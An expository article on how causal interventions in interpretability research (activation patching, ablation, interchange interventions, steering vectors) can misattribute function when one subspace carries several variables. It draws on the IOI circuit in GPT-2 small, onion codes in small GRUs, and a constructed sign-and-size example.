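# How causal interventions misattribute function when one subspace serves several variables

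## Background: how researchers test what part of a network does

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Its main experiment is the causal intervention, in which a researcher changes some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and infers their function from how the output changes. A wrong inference is a misattribution of function. The risk grows when one subspace of the activations serves several variables, because an edit meant for one variable can disturb the others.

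Researchers can also read a network's internal state, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the input from that state. But a probe can predict a fact that the network doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and a researcher can't tell from their accuracy which direction, if any, the network relies on. According to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), this weakness probably pushed the field towards interventions, which became more widely popular in 2020.

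### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) at each token's position. The values it computes on a given input are called its activations. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small enough to analyze in detail, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

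The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. Each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and a head computes where to look separately from what to copy once it looks there. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and puts the vector through a non-linear function. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer of GPT-2 small turns the stream *x* into

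*x* + *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₂ + *m*

where each *h* is the output of one head and *m* is the output of the MLP layer. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

All these outputs add into a single vector, so they stay separate only if they occupy different parts of the space. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one per number, and an activation's coordinate along that direction is the weighted sum of its numbers. A subspace is a set of directions taken together. A single direction is a one-dimensional subspace, and a single neuron is a direction with all its weight on one number.

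A variable is a quantity that researchers think the network computes and uses, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. An activation is convenient for experiments when it has the form *a*·*u* + *b*·*v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions and *a* and *b* are the values of two variables. Replacing *a* with *a*′ changes the activation to *a*′·*u* + *b*·*v* and leaves the second variable unchanged. Some networks have this form by construction. For example, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformers, gives each program variable its own orthogonal subspace.

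Training does not guarantee that each variable gets its own subspace. A subspace is shared when its activations carry two or more variables that cannot be separated into smaller linear subspaces. The hardest form of sharing is a non-linear code, in which the variable cannot be read or changed along any single fixed direction. Components do not correspond one-to-one with variables either. Mueller and colleagues report that attention heads almost always serve several functions, so finding that a head matters does not show which of its functions mattered.

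A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together produce one behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. More than one circuit can pass this test, so a published circuit is one adequate description of how a model does a task, and there may be others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but a core common to most of the token-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest, and the study found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things.

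### Patching, ablation and interchange

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model processes the landmark, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence, overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the stored value, and compares the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". Both inputs are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch keeps those features the same and tests only the effect of changing the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where the difference between the two sentences affects the scores.

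Patching can run in two directions. Noising puts a value from a corrupted input, where the behaviour fails, into a run on a clean input. A drop in performance suggests that the component was necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run, and a recovery suggests that the component was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric and can pick out different components of the same circuit.

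Researchers usually measure a patch's effect by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a competing one. This measure is useful because it ignores anything that raises both scores equally. However, a corrupted run tends to favour the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately.

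Ablation replaces an activation to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a randomly drawn input. If performance falls, researchers usually conclude that the component did something the task needs. The choice of replacement matters because zero has no special meaning inside a network and may be an unusual value for the activation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose using the constant that harms performance least.

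An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a specific hypothesis. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might follow and picks one of its variables. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the algorithm might store the position of the repeated name (here the second of the two) and then output the name in the other position, "Mary". The researcher then chooses a source input in which the first name is the repeated one. If the algorithm used the source input's value for the variable while processing the original sentence, it would answer "John". The researcher therefore takes the activation of the component or subspace that supposedly holds the variable from the source run, patches it into the original run, and checks whether the network also answers "John".

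Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each match as evidence for the hypothesis and IIA as a measure of how faithfully the algorithm describes the network. A high IIA supports a stronger claim than the other two methods do, namely that this part of the network plays the role of a specific named variable. When the variable may be spread across many neurons, researchers use an invertible function to convert the activation to new coordinates, swap the relevant coordinates, and convert back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this as a distributed interchange intervention.

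### The indirect object identification circuit

Researchers using all these methods often study the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model must complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A short algorithm suffices for the task: find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

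The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a kind of activation patching in which the change travels only along chosen connections. They first found the attention heads that produce the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the start of the model. The resulting circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
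|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Look from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
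| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy names when the Name Movers are out of action |

The S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for "subject", the repeated name, matter most for the question of shared subspaces because their output carries two variables. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal, which is the name that occurred twice, and the position signal, which is where that name first appeared. To separate their effects, they built sets of sentences with different combinations of the two signals and patched in the heads' outputs from each set. Reversing only the token signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. Across all the sets, the logit difference is approximately 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*, with a mean error of 7%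 of the baseline. Here *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal.

So the effects of the two variables on the output roughly add. The experiment separated the two signals through the choice of sentences and did not look for directions in the heads' output, so its results are consistent with the heads storing the variables in two separate subspaces or in a shared one.

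On its own, the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something in the model that contributes to the task. They also did not analyze what happens inside the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task without the MLP layers after the first.

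Later measurements also cast doubt on some of the labels. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied the four Backup Name Movers that most resemble ordinary Name Movers and found that three of them have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, so "Backup" is a poor name for those three. The original study had already reported that one of the Negative Name Movers begins to help once the Name Movers are removed. Even so, Vaidvanathan and colleagues regard the IOI circuit as the nearest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model, partly because its discoverers removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones. That is why researchers so often use it to test the methods themselves.

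### How the inference goes wrong

When patching, ablation or an interchange intervention on part of a network changes the output, researchers may infer that the part carries the variable they are testing. This inference depends on the assumption that the edit changed that variable and no other information in the network. The assumption is safe when each variable has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the researcher has found the right one, but in other cases researchers need evidence for it.

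Papers seldom state such assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three more behind activation patching: that the chosen components account for all the relevant pathways, that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway, and that the output measure reflects the property of interest. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them in part. The audit doesn't show how common the omission is across the field, because Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them. The sample does include some of the field's best-known work, such as the IOI paper.

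Misattribution takes three forms. One is false credit, where researchers conclude that a component or subspace carries a variable, or carries it alone, when it does not. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when patching linear subspaces. The patch can act through a normally inactive pathway, so the output can change just as the hypothesis predicts, with no sign of error, even if the behaviour does not depend on the patched direction.

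False blame means attributing a failure to a component when the failure came from disturbing something else. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a simple way this can happen. All components communicate through the residual stream, so setting an irrelevant head to zero can push later heads, which do matter, into states they would not normally enter. Performance drops, and the irrelevant head looks important. The paper offers this as an intuition, and measurements by Li and Janson support it. They distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", in which the replacement value feeds misleading information to the rest of the network. For the median component on the IOI task, spoofing accounted for about two thirds or more of the damage under zero, mean and resample ablation. This result concerns ablation in general,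 regardless of how the component encodes information.

The opposite failure is a missed function, where the part does carry the variable but the experiment shows little or no effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who saw only that number would have ruled out the most important heads. Patching one head at a time can also hide them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one Name Mover ranks first among the 144 heads under denoising but only twelfth under noising.

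These errors have different causes and remedies. One cause is that one subspace encodes several variables. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the S-Inhibition heads stored position and token in the same subspace, and that a patch meant to reverse the position also reversed the token. By the figures above, the logit difference would fall by 6.71, and the researcher would attribute the whole drop to position, although the position signal alone accounts for 4.54.

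Interventions can also misattribute function because a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, even when every variable has its own subspace. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether patching a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after a change to an earlier head. Patching one component at a time is generally not enough to determine this. The interaction effect is the part of a measured effect that varies with the state of the other components.

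An edit can also create an off-distribution activation, one that no normal input produces. The test then measures how the network responds to that activation rather than to normal ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in theory and by experiment that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution, though the paper counts only some of these shifts as harmful. Overwriting part of a shared code may cause such a shift by leaving a mixture of old and new values that matches no input.

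Experiments on trained language models have documented both interaction effects and off-distribution activations, but researchers have studied shared non-linear codes far less. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues found that most causal work treated representations as linear and that non-linear features had not been studied extensively. Much of the case against ordinary interventions on shared non-linear codes therefore starts from results about linear subspaces, or about interventions in general, and needs a further argument to show that those results apply.

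## How one subspace can carry several variables

Networks often store more variables than they have dimensions. One way is superposition, where each variable has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. An edit along one direction then slightly changes the other variables, by an amount researchers can estimate. Variables can also share a non-linear code, which is harder to work with because an edit can change several variables at once or fail to change the intended one.

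### Superposition

A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose an activation is *a*·*u* + *b*·*v*, where *u* and *v* have length 1 and an overlap (dot product) of *c*. Reading the activation along *u* gives *a* + *c*·*b* instead of *a*. Adding *u* to the activation raises *a* by 1, as intended, but also raises the reading along *v* by *c*. If *c* is 0.05, the side effect is a twentieth of the intended effect.

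*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) presents a theorem about how such side effects reach the output. The theorem covers only linear sharing, in models whose activations are sums of a few active features. A feature here is a property of the input with its own direction. The error after an intervention has a baseline part and a part caused by the intervention, and the second part stays small when the feature directions are almost perpendicular.

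Superposition does not have to mix variables. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, point out that many features are mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", for example, it cannot be any other token. They trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The trained network gave overlapping directions to features in the same group, but placed the two groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces.

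Each group here behaves like one variable with 20 possible values. Only directions for values of the same variable overlap, so swapping a whole five-dimensional subspace would change one variable without changing the other. Superposition therefore interferes with interventions mainly when directions for different variables overlap, and the interference is proportional to the overlap.

### The repeat task: positions stored at different scales

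*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example of a shared non-linear code. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a single vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Csordás and colleagues trained a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. As the network repeats them, each token it produces becomes its next input.

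When the input ends, everything the network retains about the sequence has to be in the hidden state. The natural variables are the positions in the sequence, and the value of each is the token at that position. The researchers trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, five of each size. The smallest networks repeated 95% of test sequences without error, those with 64 numbers repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated nearly all.

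Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the hidden state in which each variable has its own coordinates. Their variant also learned which coordinates belonged to which position. They ran the network on two sequences and copied the coordinates for a random set of positions from one run into the other. The intervention counted as successful only if the network then produced exactly the right mixture of the two sequences. It succeeded every time with a hidden state of size 1,024 and never with sizes 48 and 64.

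The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would be useful because the network could match the token it had just produced with the first member of a pair and output the second. Each token except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so changing one token usually meant replacing two variables. This hypothesis explained the networks with 256 numbers, with an accuracy of 0.97, but it also failed for those with 48 and 64.

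The GRU's gates suggested a third hypothesis. A GRU updates each number in its hidden state by the rule

new value = (1 − *z*) × old value + *z* × candidate

where the candidate depends on the current token and the previous state, and the gate *z* lies between 0 and 1. In a network with 1,024 numbers, different gates close sharply at different times. A number stops changing once its gate has closed, so different groups of numbers preserve different positions. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates close gradually and together. Each new token therefore enters the same numbers as the last one, but with a smaller weight.

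Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model to show how a network can use such a state as a memory. Every token has a fixed vector *E*, and each position's weight is 0.4 times the one before. After three tokens the state is

*E*(first) + 0.4·*E*(second) + 0.16·*E*(third)

The combined weight of all later tokens is at most two thirds of the first token's weight, so the first token dominates the state and a simple classifier can identify it. The model outputs that token, receives it back as input and subtracts its vector, which leaves the second token dominant. The researchers call this an onion representation because the model removes tokens one at a time, like layers. All five copies they trained repeated the validation sequences perfectly.

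The state is a sum of vectors, but no direction is specific to one position. To see why, suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and consider the coordinate along the vector for token C in the three-token state above.

| Positions that hold C | Coordinate along C | Is the third token C? |
|---|---|---|
| Third only | 0.16 | Yes |
| Second only | 0.40 | No |
| Second and third | 0.56 | Yes |
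| First only | 1.00 | No |
| First and third | 1.16 | Yes |

Sequences with and without C in third place alternate as the coordinate increases, so no threshold can separate the two groups. Replacing the coordinate with its value from another sequence doesn't isolate the third position either, because it replaces the information about whether C appears in each of the three positions.

Csordás and colleagues tested the third hypothesis on the real networks with a different edit. To change the token at position *j*, they added *s*ⱼ × (*E*(new token) − *E*(old token)) to the hidden state. They learned the token vectors *E* and the scales *s*ⱼ for this edit. Each number in the state has its own scale, which varies mainly exponentially with position. The table gives the average accuracy of all three interventions.

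| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled token vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

When the researchers fixed the two parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy with scaled vectors fell to 21%.

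Csordás and colleagues tested whether the zeros in the first row arose only because DAS fails on small hidden states. They trained GRUs that received no tokens while repeating and so could not peel off layers. At size 64, the linear intervention on pairs reached 0.95 in these networks, so DAS can find linear subspaces in a state that small when they exist. The test is less informative at size 48, where the GRU trained this way did not learn the task well and no intervention scored above 0.24.

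Probes gave similar results. In the ordinary networks with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time, and a small non-linear network recovered it 4% of the time. A probe that subtracted one token at a time recovered it 97% of the time. The whole sequence was there, but it was hard to extract without following the order in which the network reads it.

However, success with scaled vectors does not prove that a network uses this code. The same intervention scored 0.94 at size 1,024, where every position has its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because the gates of large networks also close in a regular order, which the learned scales can imitate. A researcher who tried only this intervention on a large network could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network stores the sequence in this code. The evidence for the small networks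 is convincing because the linear interventions failed there and the scaled one succeeded.

Small networks may use the onion code because it needs fewer directions. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination would take 270 directions, but a vector of 64 numbers has room for at most 64 perpendicular ones. The onion code needs only 30, one for each token, and uses a different scale for each position. Its disadvantage is that the network can only read the sequence in order.

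This is direct evidence of a shared non-linear code, and it shows how easily researchers could miss a function. Anyone who tested only linear subspaces at size 64 would have found zero accuracy, even though the state held the entire sequence. The evidence comes only from small recurrent networks on one artificial task. Csordás and colleagues think transformers could learn similar codes, but they did not test this.

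### Circles, products and changing contents

Edits along a single direction also fail on other codes, though some are easier to handle. The next section works through the simplest case, a number whose sign carries one variable and whose size carries another. Circular codes are well documented in language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

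Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). Copying only April's first coordinate into January's activation gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is not a month. Copying both coordinates gives April. The month therefore has a two-dimensional linear subspace rather than a single direction, and researchers can safely swap the whole plane. For this reason, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe such features as linear but multi-dimensional, whereas Lee and colleagues class circles as non-linear.

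A spiral adds a coordinate that keeps growing as the circle repeats. Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in three language models. The growing coordinate and the circle can occupy separate linear subspaces, but they are not independent, because a number's size determines its place in the cycle. Changing one without the other should therefore produce a point off the spiral that corresponds to no number. Number representations may also mix different kinds of information. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the distance between two numbers' activations reflected both their numerical difference and how differently they are written.

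Product codes combine two vectors by multiplication. To represent a sentence, a product code multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and adds the results. This distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", which a plain sum of word vectors cannot do. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted codes of this kind to the activations of seven language models. When they replaced the real activations with the fitted ones, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

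Although these codes involve multiplication, a linear operation can still recover exactly which word fills each role, provided no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. So "which word is the subject" has a linear subspace. But no single direction moves every word to a new role. Moving a word from subject to object changes the activation by the word's vector times the difference between the two role vectors, so each word needs a different edit. The right edit can still change a word's role. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, moving "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" makes the network behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

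The same activations can thus encode one variable linearly and another non-linearly. Researchers encountered this in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested a non-linear code. But probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's were 99% accurate.

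A stone's colour follows from who owns it and which colour is to move. If we code ownership as +1 for the current player and −1 for the opponent, and the turn as +1 for black and −1 for white, then a stone is black exactly when the product of the two is +1. This is an exclusive-or, up to a swap of the labels. If a network stores ownership and turn along separate directions, black stones lie at two opposite corners of a square and white stones at the other two, so no straight line separates them. The code will therefore look complicated to a researcher looking for colour, even though it stores ownership simply.

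Geiger and colleagues construct a small circuit to show how intervening on a subspace that carries several variables can mislead researchers. An algorithm has two yes-or-no variables, *B*₁ and *B*₂, and outputs whether they are equal. The circuit stores *B*₁ directly, but instead of *B*₂ it stores *D*, which is "yes" when *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal and "no" otherwise. Suppose that both variables are "yes", so *D* is also "yes". If a researcher changes only the stored *B*₁ to "no", *D* remains "yes", so the implied value of *B*₂ becomes "no" as well. The output stays the same, although changing only *B*₁ in the algorithm would change it.

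To change *B*₁ alone, the researcher would have to change *D* too. Without that second edit, *B*₁ appears to do nothing. Geiger and colleagues allow that a circuit built this way may not really implement the algorithm. The circuit was designed by hand, so the example shows that the error is possible but doesn't show that it occurs in trained networks.

A subspace may also carry different variables for different inputs. Huang and Hahn developed a method that divides activation space into perpendicular subspaces without requiring the variables to be specified in advance. It rotates the space so that each activation lies close to some other activation within every subspace, and it merges subspaces that share a lot of information. To interpret a subspace, they collected inputs whose activations point in nearly the same direction within it.

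In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn found a 64-dimensional subspace after the fifth layer that seems to carry two variables. When the current token was fairly rare and had already appeared in the text, the subspace grouped it with other repeated tokens, regardless of which tokens they were. Otherwise, it grouped activations by the current token's identity. If the subspace does carry both variables, a patch meant to transfer "this token is a repeat" would sometimes transfer the token's identity instead. But Huang and Hahn warn that their method may have failed to separate a repetition subspace from a token subspace. They also based their interpretation on which activations were similar, not on interventions, so this is only a possible case of sharing.

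### How common non-linear codes are in language models

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. They knew about the circles but counted them as linear. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) has since reported such a feature in two pretrained chat models. However, the evidence depends on a learned non-linear alignment map, and a sufficiently flexible map can produce effects that are weak evidence of how the network itself encodes the variable.

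Linear codes have more support. Lee and colleagues list eleven papers with examples of linear representations and six with counterexamples, including the repeat-task study and the work on circles and spirals. These counts do not show how common each kind of code is. Lee and colleagues note that many more papers assume linearity to justify methods that can only find linear codes. They argue that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and that evidence for one feature does not carry over to another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features have linear codes "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that many features are approximately linear.

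Training can also favour separate subspaces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five parallel hidden processes. Each token encoded the combined output of all five. To predict the next token, a transformer could estimate the state of each process separately, which takes 10 dimensions in total, or keep one joint estimate over all combinations of their states, which takes 242.

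By the end of training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Each process had roughly two dimensions of its own, nearly perpendicular to those of the other processes. The result held in larger models that had room for the joint estimate, so lack of space does not explain it. Recurrent networks gave partly similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made the best estimates for the five processes depend on each other, so estimating each process separately lost useful information. The transformers still learned separate subspaces first. They kept these subspaces when there was little noise, but with more noise their representations later spread into additional dimensions to recover the lost information. These experiments used synthetic data, but they suggest that variables are more likely to share a subspace if they remain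 correlated given what the network has seen. A joint estimate would be hard to edit for the same reason as a product code, because the edit needed to change one process would depend on the states of the others.

Huang and Hahn looked for separate subspaces in real language models, including at points on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all in one). They consider a score above 0.6 good. Their method averaged 0.71 across five tests and three ways of scoring, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces.

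Two of the tests concern the S-Inhibition heads, whose output carries both the position and the name of the repeated person. In the residual stream after the ninth layer, patching the position gave a concentration of 0.63. One 32-dimensional subspace had an effect of 2.31 on the logit difference, and the next largest effect was 0.78. Patching the name gave a lower concentration of 0.50, which means its effect was more spread out. Position therefore seems to be mostly in one small subspace, which makes it less likely that the two variables fully share a code. But the scores do not measure how much the subspaces for name and position overlap.

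To test larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that conflict with known facts, such as a text stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can complete a later sentence about Planck with "Physics", from memory, or "Literature", from the text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the unpatched model followed the text about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace with activations from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no remembered facts, raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace with activations from a prompt that disrupted only the information in the text did not change how often the model answered from memory. A different 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the text. They found similar separation in Gemma-2-2B.

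This is good evidence that some variables in real language models have separate linear subspaces. It is less informative about other variables, because the method can only divide the space into perpendicular linear parts. It could not identify an onion code, and it merges closely related variables, such as a city's country and continent. Huang and Hahn could not interpret two of the eleven subspaces even in the layer of GPT-2 small that they examined most closely.

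Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models may be under the same pressure to save space as their small GRUs, since they represent a huge number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. But the GRUs used linear subspaces once they had enough room, and language models can instead save space through superposition. It is therefore unclear whether any variables in language models share a non-linear code. Linear interventions alone cannot settle this, because a linear search can miss information that a model uses, as it did in the 64-number GRUs.

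## A worked example: two variables in one number

A network can store two variables in a single number *h* if variable *A* sets the sign of *h* and variable *B* sets its size. Suppose the size is 1 or 2, so *h* is −2, −1, 1 or 2, each equally often. This example is constructed and its results follow from arithmetic, so they show what interventions would do to such a code but not whether trained networks use one.

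Two later parts of the network use *h*. The sign reader outputs "positive" if *h* is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The size reader outputs 2 if the size of *h* exceeds 1.5, and 1 otherwise. The size reader can be built from two ordinary neurons, one active when *h* is above 1.5 and one active when *h* is below −1.5.

The code is non-linear because increasing *h* raises *B* when *h* is positive and lowers it when *h* is negative. The subspace holds a single number, so it can't be divided into smaller subspaces. The small repeat-task networks had a similar problem because they stored several positions at different scales along the same directions. *The Sign Code* (2026) splits the outputs of real neurons into sign and magnitude in the same way, which is possible for several common types of neuron. However, a network doesn't necessarily store a separate variable in each part.

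### Averages that hide *B*

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its activations. According to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), the most common way to build one for a language model is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activation separately over inputs with each of a variable's two values, then subtracts one average from the other.

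When *B* is 1, *h* is −1 or 1, and when *B* is 2, *h* is −2 or 2. The average is 0 in both cases, so the researcher finds no direction for *B* and misses this function of *h*, even though *h* determines *B* exactly.

Changing *B* from 1 to 2 adds 1 to a positive *h* and subtracts 1 from a negative one, so the individual differences cancel in the average even though none of them is small. Partial cancellation happens in real models too. In the datasets where steering worked worst, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector. This result is about steering in general, since differences can point in conflicting directions for many reasons besides a shared non-linear code.

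A linear probe has the same problem. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if the average activation is the same for every value of a variable, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is convex, so a standard linear probe for *B* would do best by ignoring *h*.

A threshold chosen by hand does somewhat better. The rule "*B* is 2 when *h* is above 1.5" is right for −1, 1 and 2 and wrong for −2, so its accuracy is 75%, and no single threshold is more accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

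Slightly more flexible probes can read *B* perfectly. A quadratic probe can use *h*², which is 1 when *B* is 1 and 4 when *B* is 2. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem to polynomial probes, where hiding a variable requires more than matching averages. A classifier that picks the highest of several linear scores can also read *B*. If three classes have the scores *h* − 1.5, 0 and −*h* − 1.5, the second score is highest exactly when *B* is 1. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows more generally that the labels from a classifier with more than two classes can reveal a variable that is hidden from linear predictors.

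### An edit to *A* that also changes *B*

The difference of means finds a direction for *A*. The average of *h* is 1.5 when *A* is positive and −1.5 when *A* is negative, so the difference is 3. To switch *A*, the researcher adds 3 to a negative *h* or subtracts 3 from a positive one. The table compares this edit with two others.

| | *h* = −2 | *h* = −1 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
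| Value of *A* | negative | negative | positive | positive |
| Value of *B* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *h* after the mean-difference edit | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| *h* after reversing the sign | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| *h* after zero or mean ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean-difference edit switches *A* every time, as intended, but it also flips *B* every time. Suppose some behaviour depends only on *B*. A researcher who moves *h* along the "*A* direction" sees the behaviour change on every input and wrongly concludes that it depends on *A*.

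The edit fails because the right amount to add depends on *B*. Switching *A* alone requires adding 2 to −1 but adding 4 to −2. The mean difference is 3, which is wrong for both. No other fixed amount switches *A* and preserves *B* for both values. Adding slightly more than 2 preserves *B* only for −1, and adding more than 3.5 preserves it only for −2.

Every edited value is one that *h* takes on normal inputs, so checking *h* for unusual values would not reveal the error. Grant and colleagues constructed a different failure using a mean-difference edit. On one of two inputs, the edit produces the intended answer only because it activates a neuron that is inactive on all normal inputs. A researcher could detect that failure by looking at the activations.

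Grant and colleagues also describe a subspace whose value affects the output only through its sign. Changing the value's magnitude can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally, but the output stays the same, so they call the change harmless for a claim about which directions matter. To a researcher who checks only the sign reader, *h* looks like such a subspace, and an edit from −1 to 2 seems as good as one from −1 to 1. The difference between the edits matters when something depends on *B*. Grant and colleagues warn that an edit can have no effect in some contexts and change behaviour in others, so a test set without prompts that use *B* would hide the problem.

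Side effects are common when researchers steer real models. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for such edits, found that changing how a model refuses requests consistently changed its social behaviours too, including when the edit used a difference of means. The benchmark tests interventions in general and does not show why the behaviours change together, but overlapping linear directions could produce the same effect.

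Multiplying *h* by −1 is a reflection that switches *A* and preserves *B*. Adding a constant can't do this, because −1 has to move by 2 and −2 by 4. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) uses reflections to edit language model activations, partly because a reflection preserves the vector's length.

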